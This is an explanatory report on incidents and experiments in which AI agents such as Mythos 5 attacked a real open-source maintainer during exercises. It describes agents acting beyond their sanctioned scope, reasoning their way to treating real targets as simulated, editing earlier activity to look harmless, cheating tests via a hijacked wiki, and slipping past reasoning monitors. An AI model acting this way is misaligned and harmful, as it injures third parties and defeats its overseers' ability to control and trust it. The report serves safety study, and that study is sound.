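An AISI experiment shows why "over-persistent" may be too mild a word. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack on the open-source project in a simulation without internet access. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

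With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour motivated reasoning, because Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The real incident also involved deception. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

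All of this behaviour can be explained without a hidden plan. A model intent on sabotage would have had little reason to stop in 22 of 25 runs just because of an instruction in its notes. But the maintainer would have suffered the same harm whatever the cause, and a safeguard that works whatever policy the model follows would have prevented it.

The right remedy still depends on the cause. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions are an easy and useful fix for a confused or overeager agent, but they would do nothing to stop a hostile one. Giving agents a way to abandon an impossible task might also have helped the early version of Opus 4.6.

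Motivated reasoning can also defeat a safeguard unintentionally. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Evaluators should test such monitors on sincere-sounding mistakes as well as deliberate lies.

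These agents were also easier to catch than the hostile AI that a control evaluation assumes. They mostly acted as soon as they saw an opening, whereas a hostile AI could wait for a better moment. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic within days.

### How much the incidents can prove

The public knows about these cases mainly because companies chose to describe them, sometimes after a delay. Calcalist reports, citing Reuters, that OpenAI officials knew for weeks that agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to cheat in tests, but did not disclose it until the story became public. OpenAI has acknowledged that the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing such incidents. Out-Law notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, though AISI's independent discovery of similar behaviour makes that hard to believe.

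Outside investigators depend on the companies for access. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its incidents, read transcripts and question staff. Infosecurity Magazine points out that this came a day after the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld its newer Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

Failure rates are also mostly unknown. Anthropic first found three incidents in a review of about 141,000 runs, but BTW Media warns against calculating a rate from these numbers because the runs differed in model, configuration and opportunity to do harm. The review also missed a set of runs that contained a fourth incident, so Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The wider search found no other cases as serious, but like the first, it relied on automated tools. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the wider search had flagged.

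AISI's figures are better because they include the uneventful runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5 and one of 35 (about 3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, one agent had left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. The rates also come from one difficult exercise with the filters off, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would do such things during an everyday task such as booking a flight.

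Anthropic has also changed its explanation of its first three incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

Researchers do not yet agree on whether newer models have improved. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the difference, and found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from the later Opus 5.5, but think this may be partly because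 the model more often suspected it was in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as the main disagreement between the two organisations. Both explanations could be partly right, and it will be hard to separate them using simulations alone.
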